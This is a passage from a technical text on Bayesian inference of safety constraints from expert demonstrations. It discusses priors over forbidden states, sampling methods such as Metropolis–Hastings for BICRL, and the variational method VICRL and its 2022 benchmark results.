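The demonstrations can change the belief about an irrelevant state $s$ only by changing beliefs about other states. The prior's conditional probability $p(z_s \mid z_{-s})$ then determines how those changes affect the belief about $s$. Any method that yields a new belief about $s$ therefore relies on an assumed link between $s$ and other states.

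### Independent priors and their limits

A uniform prior over all sets of forbidden states favours no set, but it implies strong beliefs about how many states are forbidden, because it makes each state forbidden independently with probability 1/2. For 100 irrelevant states, the prior probability that all of them are safe is $2^{-100}$, about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, and the probability that between 40 and 60 of them are forbidden is about 96%.

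A sparse prior sets the probability of each state, written $q$ here, well below 1/2. With $q = 0.01$, the chance that all 100 irrelevant states are safe is 0.37. With $q = 0.1$ it is still only about 0.00003. Five trips through B give these results:

| Prior $q$ | A forbidden | C forbidden | D forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
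| 0.9 | above 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

According to Liu and colleagues, BICRL starts from an uninformative prior and then uses each run's posterior as the prior for the next. This is ordinary updating if every run has new demonstrations, but if the runs reuse the same ones, the evidence is counted several times. In the example with $q = 0.1$, four passes over the same five trips would take C from 0.31 to 0.97, while D would remain at 0.1 and so would not reveal the error.

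Two familiar rules of thumb turn out to be extreme versions of the independent prior. For a set $C$ of $|C|$ forbidden states,

$$p(C \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid C)\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{|C|} .$$

As $q$ approaches 1, each extra forbidden state multiplies the weight by an ever larger number. The posterior therefore concentrates on the largest set of forbidden states that the demonstrations permit, which is every state they never visited.

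As $q$ approaches 0, the posterior concentrates on the smallest constraint set with nonzero likelihood. For the perfect demonstrator on the nine-cell grid, that set is {x}. A noisy demonstrator could have produced its path with nothing forbidden, so the limit there is the empty set. In the three-route example, the posterior for A has already fallen to 0.09 at $q = 0.001$. Anyone who wants to infer a few well-supported constraints therefore needs a small, fixed $q$ above 0.

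The choice of prior is easy to miss in methods that return a single constraint. Taking logarithms of the formula shows that the most probable set maximises the log-likelihood minus a penalty of $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$ per forbidden state. Scobee and Sastry consider a size penalty of this sort but reject it because the number of combinations grows exponentially, which makes it too hard to compute. Their algorithm adds a constraint only if it reduces the mismatch between predicted and observed behaviour by more than a fixed threshold, 0.1 in their main 2019 experiments. In an environment without randomness, that reduction equals $-\log(1-m)$, so the algorithm never adds a constraint with $m$ below about 0.095. A Bayesian who added constraints one at a time would compare $-N\log(1-m)$ with the penalty. The two rules agree if $q$ is about 0.38 with five demonstrations, or about 1 in 22,000 with a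 hundred. A fixed threshold therefore acts like a prior whose $q$ shrinks as data accumulates, which is hard to defend as a belief about the world.

The false constraint at the edge of the demonstrated area in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* shows what can happen with no sparse prior at all. The first three constraints raised the likelihood of the 100 demonstrations drastically, and the gains fell off after the fourth. The fifth was still correct, and the mistake came with the sixth. (The paper's main text describes the true constraints as recovered by the fifth step, while its figure caption mentions the missed ones outside the area.)

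Such a mistake is likely at the boundary, because noisy demonstrators stray a little beyond their usual routes. Cells there have a small but real probability $m$ of being entered if allowed, while for distant cells $m$ is almost zero. If a demonstrator enters an allowed cell in 3% of runs, it will miss that cell in all of 100 runs with probability 0.05, so about one in twenty such cells would go unvisited. Ignoring the randomness of the moves, the likelihood then favours forbidding the unvisited cell by 21 to 1. The posterior probability that it is forbidden is 0.95 with a prior probability of $q = 0.5$, 0.70 with $q = 0.1$ and 0.18 with $q = 0.01$. A sparse prior prevents the false alarm, but it would also cause a true constraint with the same $m$ to be missed.

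### Priors that link states

An independent prior treats a puddle beside a known puddle like any other cell. Suppose instead that the prior links A and D because both are wet. Each still has a prior probability of 0.1 of being forbidden, but D's probability is 0.7 if A is forbidden and 0.033 if A is allowed, which keeps its overall probability at 0.1. Five trips through B raise A's probability to 0.93 and D's to 0.65, although D is on no route. If D instead resembles B, which the demonstrator entered, D's probability falls to 0.033. The three priors all give every cell a marginal probability of 0.1, but they lead to posterior probabilities of 0.10, 0.65 and 0.03 for D.

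Features are the most direct way to link undemonstrated states to demonstrated ones. In Scobee and Sastry's method, a feature constraint forbids every state-action pair with a given property, including pairs that no demonstration came near. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), the user supplies a function that turns each state-action pair into the constraint network's input. If this function leaves out speed, the network has to treat a position as equally safe at every speed. This restriction is a strong prior, even though the method has no explicit prior distribution.

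Assuming a fixed family of constraint shapes also links beliefs about different states. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) describes the constraint by a few parameters and finds all the parameter values for which the demonstrations are locally optimal, meaning that no small permitted change would improve them. It assumes that the demonstrations are equally probable under each of these values, so the update removes all other values and rescales the prior over those that remain. Suppose a demonstrator brushes past the near edge of a rectangular obstacle whose depth has a uniform prior between 0 and 10 metres. This fixes the position of the near edge but leaves the prior over depth unchanged. A point 3 metres behind the edge is therefore forbidden with probability 0.7 and a point 8 metres behind it with probability 0.2. Both probabilities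 come entirely from the assumed shape and the prior over depth.

A Gaussian process links states by distance without assuming a fixed shape for the forbidden region. It places a distribution on functions $g$, and a state $s$ is forbidden if $g(s) > 0$. A common choice sets the correlation between the values of $g$ at two states to $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between them and $\ell$ is the length scale. If the process has mean zero and one state is forbidden, another state is forbidden with probability 0.71 at a distance of one length scale, 0.54 at two and 0.50 at three. Far from the data, the process returns to its prior mean, and a mean of zero gives a probability of 1/2. A user who believes that forbidden states are rare has to lower the mean. For a prior probability of 0.1, the mean must be 1.28 standard deviations below zero.

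A hierarchical prior also treats the frequency of forbidden states, $q$, as unknown. If $q$ is uniform between 0 and 1, each state starts with a 0.5 probability of being forbidden, as under the uniform prior over sets, but the states are no longer independent. Suppose a perfect demonstrator takes the 50-cell route that would be best if nothing were forbidden. The probability that any given irrelevant cell is forbidden then drops from 0.5 to 1/52, about 0.02. The probability that 100 irrelevant cells are all safe becomes 51/151, about 0.34, compared with $2^{-100}$ if $q$ is fixed at 1/2.

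This generalisation assumes that cells on the route are no safer than cells off it. People build roads and footpaths where the ground is sound, so the assumption may be badly wrong. (The "hierarchical" version of BICRL that Papadimitriou and colleagues propose is something else. It infers constraints separately in parts of the domain and then combines them.)

### Priors drawn from other tasks

Data from earlier tasks can supply the probabilities that the priors above leave unspecified. In reward inference, *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses expert demonstrations from training tasks with known rewards, which it describes as common in clinical and biological applications, to narrow the posterior for a new task with few demonstrations. A version for constraints could use data from buildings whose restricted areas are already mapped. If wet floors were off limits in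 nine of ten earlier buildings, and we started with a uniform prior over the fraction of buildings with that rule, the prior probability that wet floors are off limits in the next building would be 10/12, or about 0.83.

Copying a learned constraint from one machine to another is risky. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that constraint inference recovers both the states in which failure occurs and the states from which failure has become unavoidable. The second set depends on the dynamics of the system that produced the demonstrations, so it can differ between machines.

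A car driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 m/s² must start braking at least 25 metres away, so an inferred constraint would forbid being any closer at that speed. A lorry that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop from the same speed. Under a prior taken from the car, the zone between 25 and 50 metres would count as safe for the lorry, even though it could no longer stop in time. The constraint inferred from the car's behaviour therefore doesn't transfer to the lorry, although the wall's location does.

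### Assumptions in place of missing data

Sometimes a learner needs behaviour that no expert would demonstrate. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who know something the learner does not. In its main example, one door hides gold worth 10 and another hides a tiger worth −100. The expert knows which is which and opens the right door at once, while the learner can listen for the tiger first, for a reward of −1. Because listening appears in no demonstration, ordinary reward inference can penalise it as heavily as any other unvisited state, and a learner that only copies the expert picks a door at random, for an average reward of −45 before discounting.

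The method first infers a posterior over rewards from the demonstrations. It then replaces the rewards of a chosen list of undemonstrated state-action pairs with $k\,r_{\max}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and $k$ has its own prior. In the tiger example, the true reward for listening corresponds to $k = -0.1$. As the mean of $k$ rose towards 1, the learner listened for longer and found the gold more often, but at a mean of exactly 1 it never stopped listening. In a larger grid, a middle range of values led to about as much exploration as a hand-written reward did, and values outside that range led to too much or too little.

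The learner never observes a reward, so its decisions depend only on the mean of $k$, not on the width of the prior. The mean can be somewhat inaccurate, because with perfect hearing and no discounting, listening once and then opening the right door beats guessing whenever the mean is above −5.5.

The more delicate assumption for constraint inference is that the learner knows in advance which undemonstrated states it may explore, which Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Their prior covers the cost of permitted but undemonstrated actions, but which actions are permitted is specified beforehand by hand. They suggest that in practice one could compile the list of permitted states from other policies that behaved safely in the same environment.

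Zhang and colleagues have no recordings of violations, so they need some other ground for calling anything forbidden. Their method creates artificial trajectories with higher reward than the expert's. They prove that such a trajectory must break the constraint at some step, provided that the expert is globally optimal, the model of the dynamics is exact, and the learner knows the true value of the best permitted continuation. They don't expect these conditions to hold exactly. In practice, the method learns the dynamics and the values from the demonstrations, and its main version also assumes a known, differentiable reward.

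The assumption held fairly well in tests. Across five simulated robots, at least 92% of the selected trajectories contained a true violation. But the proof concerns whole trajectories, while training raises the average predicted cost of all the states along them. Between 75% and 100% of those states were truly forbidden, depending on the robot. For the robot whose constraint limited its position, none of the first states were forbidden, because position takes several steps to change.

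These artificial trajectories provide evidence about states like A, where breaking the rule would increase reward. For other states the network has to extrapolate, and the experiments suggest that the results depend on how it is trained. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on the artificial trajectories, the network rejected every transition in the test data. When they trained only on conditions for the expert's optimality, it accepted too many on four of the five robots. On a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit, 77% of the test transitions were truly allowed. The first version accepted none, the second accepted 99%, and the full method accepted 68%.

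These failures resemble the extremes of $q$ near 1 and near 0, although the method returns a single constraint and has no explicit prior. A hand-weighted term that pulls the expert's predicted costs towards zero had a similar influence. Removing it from one reduced version of the method raised the accepted share on a one-legged robot from 9% to 45%, but only slightly changed how well the network ranked forbidden states above allowed ones. For every method and maze, the researchers marked the 15% of positions with the highest predicted cost as forbidden. This fixed the size of the forbidden region beforehand, so the scores measure only how well each method located it.

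### Whether a similarity prior can be tested

One can object that linking states only replaces one assumption with another. The analyst now assumes that D is like A, or that the length scale is two metres, and the demonstrations support those claims no better than they supported a 0.1 chance that D is forbidden. In the wet-floor example, the probability that D is forbidden is 0.65 if D counts as similar to A and 0.03 if it counts as similar to B, and no number of demonstrations of the same task could settle which is right.

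A claim about similarity applies to many states in many tasks, so an analyst can test it on other tasks. For example, the analyst could take several buildings with known rules, hide the status of some wet areas, and compare how well the prior predicts that status with and without the wet-floor link. A claim about D alone cannot be tested this way as long as D stays irrelevant.

This reply seems right within limits, and is a good reason to prefer a similarity prior to an arbitrary value of $q$. But the test requires states whose status someone has established independently. If safety inspectors have checked only the places people normally go, a link that predicts those places well may still fail in a sealed plant room that neither an expert nor an inspector has entered. The test also requires the new task to resemble the old ones, so the analyst would have to run it again for a machine with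 different dynamics, such as the lorry.

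## Sampling sets of forbidden states

The likelihood and prior determine the posterior through Bayes' rule, but computing it can be very slow. With $|S|$ states there are $2^{|S|}$ sets of forbidden states. Each set changes the routes open to the modelled demonstrator, so each requires solving the planning problem again. The three-route example has four cells and therefore 16 sets. If each solution takes a hundredth of a second, the computation takes about three hours for a grid with 20 undecided cells, about four months for 30, and about 770 trillion years for 81.

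Two kinds of cells can be excluded before sampling: cells that a demonstrator visited, which are allowed under a hard constraint, and irrelevant cells, which keep their prior probability if the prior is independent. If no more than about 20 cells remain, enumerating the sets is the best method because it gives the exact answer. For larger problems, the usual choice is Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which moves between sets in small random steps so that, in the long run, the time it spends at each set is proportional to that set's posterior probability.

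### How the sampler moves

Write $z$ for a complete list of forbidden-state indicators, one per state. One step from the current list $z$ goes as follows:

1. Pick a state at random and flip its indicator, which gives a proposal $z'$.
2. Solve the planning problem under $z'$ and compute the likelihood of the demonstrations.
3. Accept the proposal with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid z')\,p(z')}{p(\mathcal{D} \mid z)\,p(z)}\right).$$

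4. If the proposal fails, stay at $z$ and count it once more.

Exact computation is slow because the denominator of Bayes' rule, $p(\mathcal{D})$, is a sum over all $2^{|S|}$ sets. This denominator is the same for $z$ and $z'$, so it cancels in the ratio of their posterior probabilities.

In the three-route example, after five trips through B, some of the possible steps have these acceptance probabilities:

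| Current set | Proposal | Likelihood ratio | Acceptance, prior 0.5 | Acceptance, prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | add C | 4.2 | 1 | 0.47 |
| {A, C} | remove C | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1 |
| {A, C} | remove A | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| {A, C} | add B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A, C} | add D | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |

With the 0.5 prior, the sampler always accepts adding C to {A} and accepts removing it about a quarter of the time. It therefore spends about four times as long at {A, C} as at {A}, which matches their exact posterior probabilities of 0.80 and 0.19. Moves between the two sets are equally frequent in each direction, since $0.80 \times 0.24 \approx 0.19 \times 1$. The same balance holds for every pair of neighbouring sets, so the long-run frequencies equal the posterior.

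These ratios follow from the factor $(1-m)^{-N}$ derived earlier. With a 0.5 prior, a hard constraint and a deterministic environment, the sampler accepts every proposal to forbid a cell that no demonstration enters. It accepts a proposal to remove a cell from the forbidden set with probability $(1-m)^N$, where $m$ is the chance that a demonstrator would enter the cell if it were allowed.

Scobee and Sastry's search, which Anwar and colleagues call greedy, always adds the constraint that raises the likelihood most and never removes one. A sampler sometimes accepts a worse set, but does so less often the worse the set is.

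The acceptance formula assumes that each proposal is as probable as its reverse. A sampler designed for rare forbidden states can break this assumption if it tosses a coin to choose between adding and removing, then picks a random allowed or forbidden state accordingly. On an 81-cell grid with five forbidden cells, the chance of proposing one particular addition is 1 in 152, while the chance of proposing its reversal from the larger set is 1 in 12. The ratio in step 3 then needs an extra factor of 152/12, or about 12.7. Without this factor, the program would run normally but sample from the wrong posterior, in which each set's weight is divided by the number of sets of the same size. This turns a uniform prior over sets into the hierarchical prior with unknown $q$ from the previous section.

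### Indicators and a penalty weight together

BICRL, the method of Papadimitriou and colleagues, samples the penalty weight $w$ along with the indicators. A sampler can propose a new weight by adding a small random number to the current one, then solve the planning problem and accept or reject the proposal as before. The later preference-based method in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* mixes indicator flips with Gaussian changes to a weight, at a rate the user sets.

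The description of BICRL in Liu and colleagues' survey does not fit such a sampler. A Metropolis–Hastings run keeps the same prior throughout, instead of replacing it with an earlier run's posterior. The survey also assigns violations an infinite cost, which would make sampling $w$ pointless because the likelihood would be the same for every positive weight.

With finite penalties, the demonstrations do provide information about $w$. For example, suppose five trips go through B and one through A, and C is allowed. If A is forbidden, the likelihood is highest at $\beta w \approx 2.0$, where it is about 11 times the likelihood with A allowed. If A is allowed, no trip breaks a rule, and $w$ does not affect the likelihood.

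This makes the prior on the penalty weight important. Suppose A has a 0.5 prior probability of being forbidden. If $\beta w$ is uniform between 0 and 10, averaging over it gives odds of 3.2 to 1 that A is forbidden. If the range is 0 to 100, the odds are 3.1 to 1 that A is allowed, because most penalties in that range are so large that the one trip through A would be almost impossible if A were forbidden. With no upper limit, the prior does not integrate to 1 and the joint posterior does not exist. A sampler would still produce output, but $w$ would drift towards infinity whenever A was allowed. An analyst who samples penalty weights should therefore choose the range deliberately and report it.

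The share of samples in which a state is forbidden estimates the marginal probability that it is forbidden, and the sample with the highest product of likelihood and prior approximates the MAP estimate. The MAP estimate can be arbitrary for irrelevant states. In the three-route example with a 0.5 prior, {A, C} and {A, C, D} have the same posterior probability, so the program may report D as either forbidden or allowed, depending on which set it reached first.

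In 2022, Papadimitriou and colleagues reported that BICRL inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods and led to safer policies. These results are evidence that the inferred constraints are useful, but they do not establish that the probabilities are right, because a method can classify most states correctly and still be badly overconfident about the rest.

### The cost of each sample

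Step 2 takes most of the computation. On a grid with no random transitions, one backward pass over $T$ time steps takes about $T \times |S| \times |A|$ updates, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. For 81 cells, 8 actions and 20 steps, that is about 13,000 updates. With 100 proposals per cell, a computer that performs a billion updates a second finishes in about a tenth of a second. For a grid of 100 by 100 cells and 200 steps, each proposal takes 16 million updates, and 100 proposals per cell means a million proposals. The same computer would then need about four and a half hours, and the sampler may need far more than 100 proposals per cell.

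Reward inference has the same computational burden. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues note that the standard Bayesian method for it solves the planning problem at every step, possibly thousands of times. *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a Berkeley thesis that includes BICRL, lists avoiding a new policy calculation at each iteration as a main advantage of the preference-based method.

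The sampler can skip some planning without changing the result. Under a hard constraint, it can reject a proposal to forbid a visited cell without any planning. For an irrelevant cell, it needs only the prior. In an environment without randomness, it can also calculate $m$ for all cells under the current set and use $(1-m)^{-N}$ to evaluate every possible addition, solving the planning problem again only when it accepts one. Evaluating a removal still requires a new solution, because $m$ must be calculated under the smaller set.

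Approximate planning is riskier because the solver's errors can add up across demonstrations, so more data require a more accurate solver. Suppose the error changes the log-probability of each demonstration by 0.02 under one set but not the other. With one demonstration, the likelihood ratio barely changes, but with 100 it changes by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

### When two explanations are far apart

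Flipping one state at a time works well when each plausible set has plausible neighbours. Suppose instead that the shortest route to a goal passes through two doorways, each three cells wide, and a perfect demonstrator takes the long way round, avoiding both. The constraint is hard, every other cell on the short route is known to be allowed, and each doorway cell is forbidden with prior probability 0.1, independently of the others.

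At least one doorway must be completely closed, since a single open cell would let the demonstrator through. Closing either doorway explains the demonstrations equally well. A sampler that flips one cell at a time can switch between these explanations only by closing the second doorway while the first remains closed, because any set with both open has zero likelihood. The posterior probability that both are closed is only about 0.0005.

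If the sampler flips only these six cells, it reaches that halfway point about once in 2,000 steps. From there it reopens one of the six at random and returns to the doorway it came from half the time, so it switches explanations about once in 4,000 steps. With a prior probability of 0.01 per cell, it switches about once in four million steps. If it can flip any cell in an 81-cell grid, both intervals are 13.5 times longer, because most proposals then concern other cells. The sparse priors that prevent false alarms can therefore make sampling much slower.

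A run of 1,000 steps would probably sample only one explanation. The estimated probability of being forbidden would then be 1 for each cell of one doorway and about 0.1 for each cell of the other, whereas the correct probability is 0.55 for all six cells.

Larger moves can solve the problem. A proposal that swaps the indicators of the first doorway with those of the second has a likelihood ratio and a prior ratio of 1, so the sampler always accepts it. But designing this move requires knowing that the two doorways are alternatives. Tempering, another common remedy, runs extra chains with the likelihood raised to a power below 1, so that they can move through poor explanations more easily. It doesn't help when the demonstrator is perfect and the constraint is hard, because a likelihood of zero raised to any positive power is still zero. It can help if the demonstrator is noisy or the penalty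 is finite.

### Checking that the sampler has run long enough

Even a sampler that moves easily between sets produces correlated samples. In the three-route example with a 0.5 prior, 1,000 steps estimate the probability that C is forbidden about as precisely as 180 independent samples would. The exact probability is 0.81, and the typical error is about 0.03 after 1,000 steps and about 0.01 after 10,000.

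The standard check is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them. The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain, and it is close to 1 if the chains agree. When one chain is stuck at each doorway, the statistic for a doorway cell is about 3.2, which clearly indicates a problem, but the check misses the problem if both chains are stuck at the same doorway, because they agree.

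If every chain starts from the same greedy solution, the chains may agree only because they share a starting point. Under a hard constraint, a chain can always start with every unvisited cell forbidden, and it is then equally likely to open either doorway first. Four chains started this way would all settle on the same explanation one time in eight. Adding chains quickly lowers that risk, but it can't reveal an explanation that no chain has come near.

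Irrelevant states provide an easy test of the program. If the prior is independent, the exact posterior probability for an irrelevant state such as D equals its prior, so any lasting difference in the samples is a sign of an error. Suppose the program tosses a coin to choose between adding and removing a state but omits the correction described above. In the three-route example, the probability for C barely changes, from 0.81 to 0.80, but the probability for D is 0.56 instead of its prior of 0.50. This test would not detect a chain stuck at one doorway.

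A stronger check is to compare the sampler with exact enumeration on small problems. A 4-by-4 grid has 65,536 possible sets of forbidden states, and evaluating all of them takes about 11 minutes at a hundredth of a second each. The analyst can then compare every marginal probability and the joint probabilities of chosen pairs of states. The small grid should include features that make sampling difficult, such as alternative doorways and stray violations, because a sampler that is accurate on an open grid may still be inaccurate on one with many corridors.

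### States forbidden together or instead of each other

The doorway samples contain more information than the six marginal probabilities of 0.55. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be two cells of the first doorway, and $b_1$ a cell of the second. In samples where $a_1$ is forbidden, $a_2$ is forbidden 92% of the time and $b_1$ only 18% of the time. Cells in the same doorway tend to be forbidden together, usually in only one doorway at a time.

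As with the two-cell corridor earlier, the marginals alone give the wrong probability that the route is open. Treating the six cells as independent puts the probability that both doorways are open at 0.70 instead of zero. The fraction of samples in which the whole route is open estimates the correct probability. The same method works for any other route or region, so there is no need to decide beforehand which combinations of states will matter.

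Papadimitriou and colleagues list active learning, in which the learner chooses what to find out next, as one use of a posterior. Because the cells are dependent, the learner can find out about several of them from one answer. If someone reveals that $a_1$ is allowed, the first doorway must be open, so all three cells of the second doorway are certainly forbidden. The learner could not infer this from the six marginals alone.

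A thousand samples of an 81-cell grid take up about ten kilobytes, while a full table of the posterior would have $2^{81}$ entries. Estimating the probability of a rare combination of forbidden states takes many more samples. For a probability of 1 in 1,000, an estimate accurate to within about 10% takes roughly 100,000 independent samples, and a claim that a route is 99.9% safe needs that sort of precision.

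### Hierarchical BICRL

Hierarchical BICRL infers constraints separately in parts of the domain and then combines them. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe its estimates as accurate and computationally efficient. Dividing the domain saves computation because there are fewer constraint sets to consider and each planning problem is smaller. An 81-cell grid has $2^{81}$ possible sets, whereas nine 3-by-3 blocks have $9 \times 2^9 = 4{,}608$ local sets in total. The division is possible because BICRL can learn from partial trajectories, and the demonstrations inside a block are usually fragments of longer trips.

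Dividing the map into blocks can also discard evidence. Suppose the two doorways lie in separate blocks and no demonstration enters either one. An inference that used only the demonstration fragments within each block would leave all six cells at their prior probability of 0.1. Multiplying the local results would give a 99.8% probability that the short route is open. The long detour is evidence against this, but it takes place elsewhere on the map. Local inference is safer where a forbidden cell causes only a small detour within its own block, such as a step around a puddle.

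### Continuous spaces

Liu and colleagues classify BICRL as a method for discrete states and actions. Positions and speeds are continuous, so using one indicator per state requires dividing the space into cells. A room 10 metres square has 10,000 cells at a resolution of 10 centimetres. Including velocity, with ten levels in each of two directions, raises the number to a million.

The independent prior then depends on the grid resolution. If each cell has a 0.1 probability of being forbidden, a square metre of floor is free with probability 0.9 when it is one cell, but only about 0.00003 when it is 100 cells. Lowering the probability per cell corrects this figure, but it also scatters the forbidden cells, whereas a real obstacle covers many neighbouring cells. Flipping one cell at a time is also less useful, because a robot can go around one small forbidden square with little loss of reward.

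Planning becomes slower too. If each proposal requires training a policy for ten minutes, 10,000 proposals take about 69 days.

Another option is to describe the constraint with a few numbers that a sampler can adjust directly, such as the four that define a rectangular obstacle aligned with the walls. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* includes a version for constraint features of an assumed parametric form. For control tasks, *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning* infers affine constraints, whose boundaries are flat, without sampling. Its method looks for the constraints under which the demonstrations come closest to satisfying the conditions for an optimum. Both approaches depend on the real constraint having roughly the assumed shape.

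When a simple shape can't describe the constraint, a more flexible function is needed, and the posterior over that function has no closed form. According to *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, earlier work projects this posterior onto a more tractable family of distributions, which avoids sampling but limits the kinds of uncertainty and dependence the result can represent.

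## Approximate posteriors over neural cost functions

A neural network can represent a constraint of almost any shape, but even a small network has thousands of weights, which makes Metropolis–Hastings sampling very slow. The usual alternative is variational inference, which approximates the posterior with the closest member of a tractable family of distributions.

### Turning inference into optimisation

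The standard measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a candidate distribution $q$ and a target $p$, it is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over draws from $q$, and it is zero only if the two are identical. Substituting Bayes' rule for the target gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(C)\,\|\,p(C\mid\mathcal D)\big] = \log p(\mathcal D) - \Big\{\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid C)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(C)\,\|\,p(C)\big]\Big\}.$$

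The intractable $\log p(\mathcal D)$ is the same for every $q$, so minimising the divergence from the posterior means maximising the expression in braces. Its first term favours constraints that explain the demonstrations, and its second penalises moving away from the prior. The expression never exceeds $\log p(\mathcal D)$, the log evidence, so it is called the evidence lower bound. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same kind of objective for rewards.

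If the family contains the true posterior, the maximization recovers it exactly. Otherwise the answer can be badly wrong. Consider again the two three-cell doorways, at least one of which must be completely closed, and suppose $q$ treats the six cells as independent. The divergence is infinite if $q$ gives any probability to an impossible set, so $q$ must make all three cells of one doorway forbidden with probability 1. The best such $q$ leaves the other three cells at their prior of 0.1, whereas the correct probability is 0.55 for all six.

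A stuck sampler gives the same wrong answer, and longer optimisation doesn't help. The user also can't detect the error from the value of the objective. The divergence here is about 0.69, but on a real problem nobody can compute it without knowing $p(\mathcal D)$.

### How VICRL works

Variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL), from the 2022 benchmark paper by Liu and colleagues, gives the feasibility $\phi(s,a)$ of each state-action pair its own Beta distribution. A neural network outputs two numbers for each pair, and applying $\log(1+e^x)$ to them gives the distribution's positive parameters $u$ and $v$.

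The mean is $u/(u+v)$, and the sum $u+v$ determines how concentrated the distribution is and how far new evidence moves it. If someone judges the action safe once, the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.67 for Beta(1, 1), but only to 0.505 for Beta(50, 50). Before that judgement, feasibility exceeds 0.10 with probability 0.9 under Beta(1, 1), and exceeds 0.44 with the same probability under Beta(50, 50).

The likelihood is the maximum-entropy model, with $\beta$ absorbed into the reward and feasibility in place of a strict rule:

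$$p(\mathcal D\mid\phi) = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{r(\tau_i)}\,\phi(\tau_i)}{Z(\phi)}, \qquad \phi(\tau)=\prod_t \phi(s_t,a_t), \qquad Z(\phi)=\int e^{r(\tau)}\phi(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

Nobody can evaluate $Z(\phi)$ directly in a continuous space, but training needs only the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the network's weights:

$$\nabla \log p(\mathcal D\mid\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t \nabla\log\phi(s_t^i,a_t^i) \;-\; N\,\mathbb E_{\hat\tau\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log\phi(\hat s_t,\hat a_t)\Big].$$

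Here $\pi_\phi$ is the policy that earns reward under the current constraint. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Set the cost of each pair to $1-\phi$ and train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under that cost. The training algorithm raises the penalty on cost while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.
2. Run the policy, then update the constraint network. The first sum in the gradient raises feasibility where the expert went, the second lowers it where the policy went, and the prior term pulls each Beta towards the prior.

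The cycle repeats until the policy behaves like the expert. In the three-route example, a policy that starts with no constraint goes through A in 60% of its runs, through C in 10% and through D in none. The expert avoids all three, so A's log-feasibility gets six times the downward push of C's, and D's gets none.

VICRL takes much less computation than sampling sets of states would in these environments. A training run on a single computer took 2 to 4 hours for simulated robots and 10 to 12 hours for a driving task.

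### The 2022 benchmark

Liu and colleagues tested VICRL on five simulated robots that had to keep to one side of a boundary, and on a highway simulation built from recordings of German traffic. The driving tasks imposed either a maximum speed of 40 m/s or a minimum gap of 20 metres. The demonstrations came from policies trained with the true constraint.

The most informative comparison is with MECL, the benchmark's version of Anwar and colleagues' method, which uses the same likelihood but learns a single constraint. The table gives the share of test runs that broke the true constraint and the average reward collected without a violation.

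| Task | Violations, VICRL | Violations, MECL | Reward, VICRL | Reward, MECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% | 40% | 3,810 | 3,020 |
| Ant | 2% | 0% | 13,700 | 8,550 |
| Pendulum | 39% | 73% | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Walker | 7% | 19% | 93 | 127 |
| Swimmer | 59% | 88% | 191 | 64 |
| Driving, speed | 24% | 31% | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| Driving, gap | 31% | 41% | 4.6 | 2.2 |

VICRL broke the constraint less often on six of the seven tasks. Two other baselines sometimes had even fewer violations. One of them, which subtracts a penalty directly from the reward, had the fewest on the swimmer (42%) and on both driving tasks (14% and 19%), but its driving rewards were far lower, at −19 and −17.

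These differences are less certain than the paper's significance marks suggest. Liu and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds on the robots and three on the driving tasks. They ran the significance tests on repeated runs of already trained models, then averaged the p-values across seeds. Repeated runs of one model are weak evidence of how a newly trained one would perform. The results table marks one baseline's 47% violation rate on the half-cheetah as significantly worse than VICRL's 0%, although the appendix gives a p-value of 0.079.

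The violation rate also reflects errors in both the learned constraint and the policy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their policy training can fail to reproduce the expert's behaviour even when the learned constraint is correct.

Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the distribution, because the policy has to satisfy all the sampled constraints and therefore acts cautiously. But *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes VICRL as using only the expected feasibility, and the arithmetic mostly supports that description. If the program draws a new $\phi$ at each step and the policy training averages over many steps, the average cost is 1 minus the mean of $\phi$. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) would both give an average cost of 0.5, so the policy would be no more careful under the more uncertain Beta(1, 1). An appendix plots a variant labelled VaR,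 the usual abbreviation for value at risk, which would use the tail of the distribution, but the main results don't separate the two variants. VICRL also replaced MECL's penalty on large constraints with the divergence from the prior, and that change alone might account for some of the improvement.

The benchmark included a 7-by-7 grid on which the researchers could compare each learned constraint with the true one. VICRL's policy matched the expert's well, but its recovered constraint differed considerably from the true one. For most methods and layouts, the recovered constraint was too large. Behaving like the expert requires a constraint that is roughly correct along attractive routes, but its accuracy elsewhere hardly matters.

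### What the prior term does

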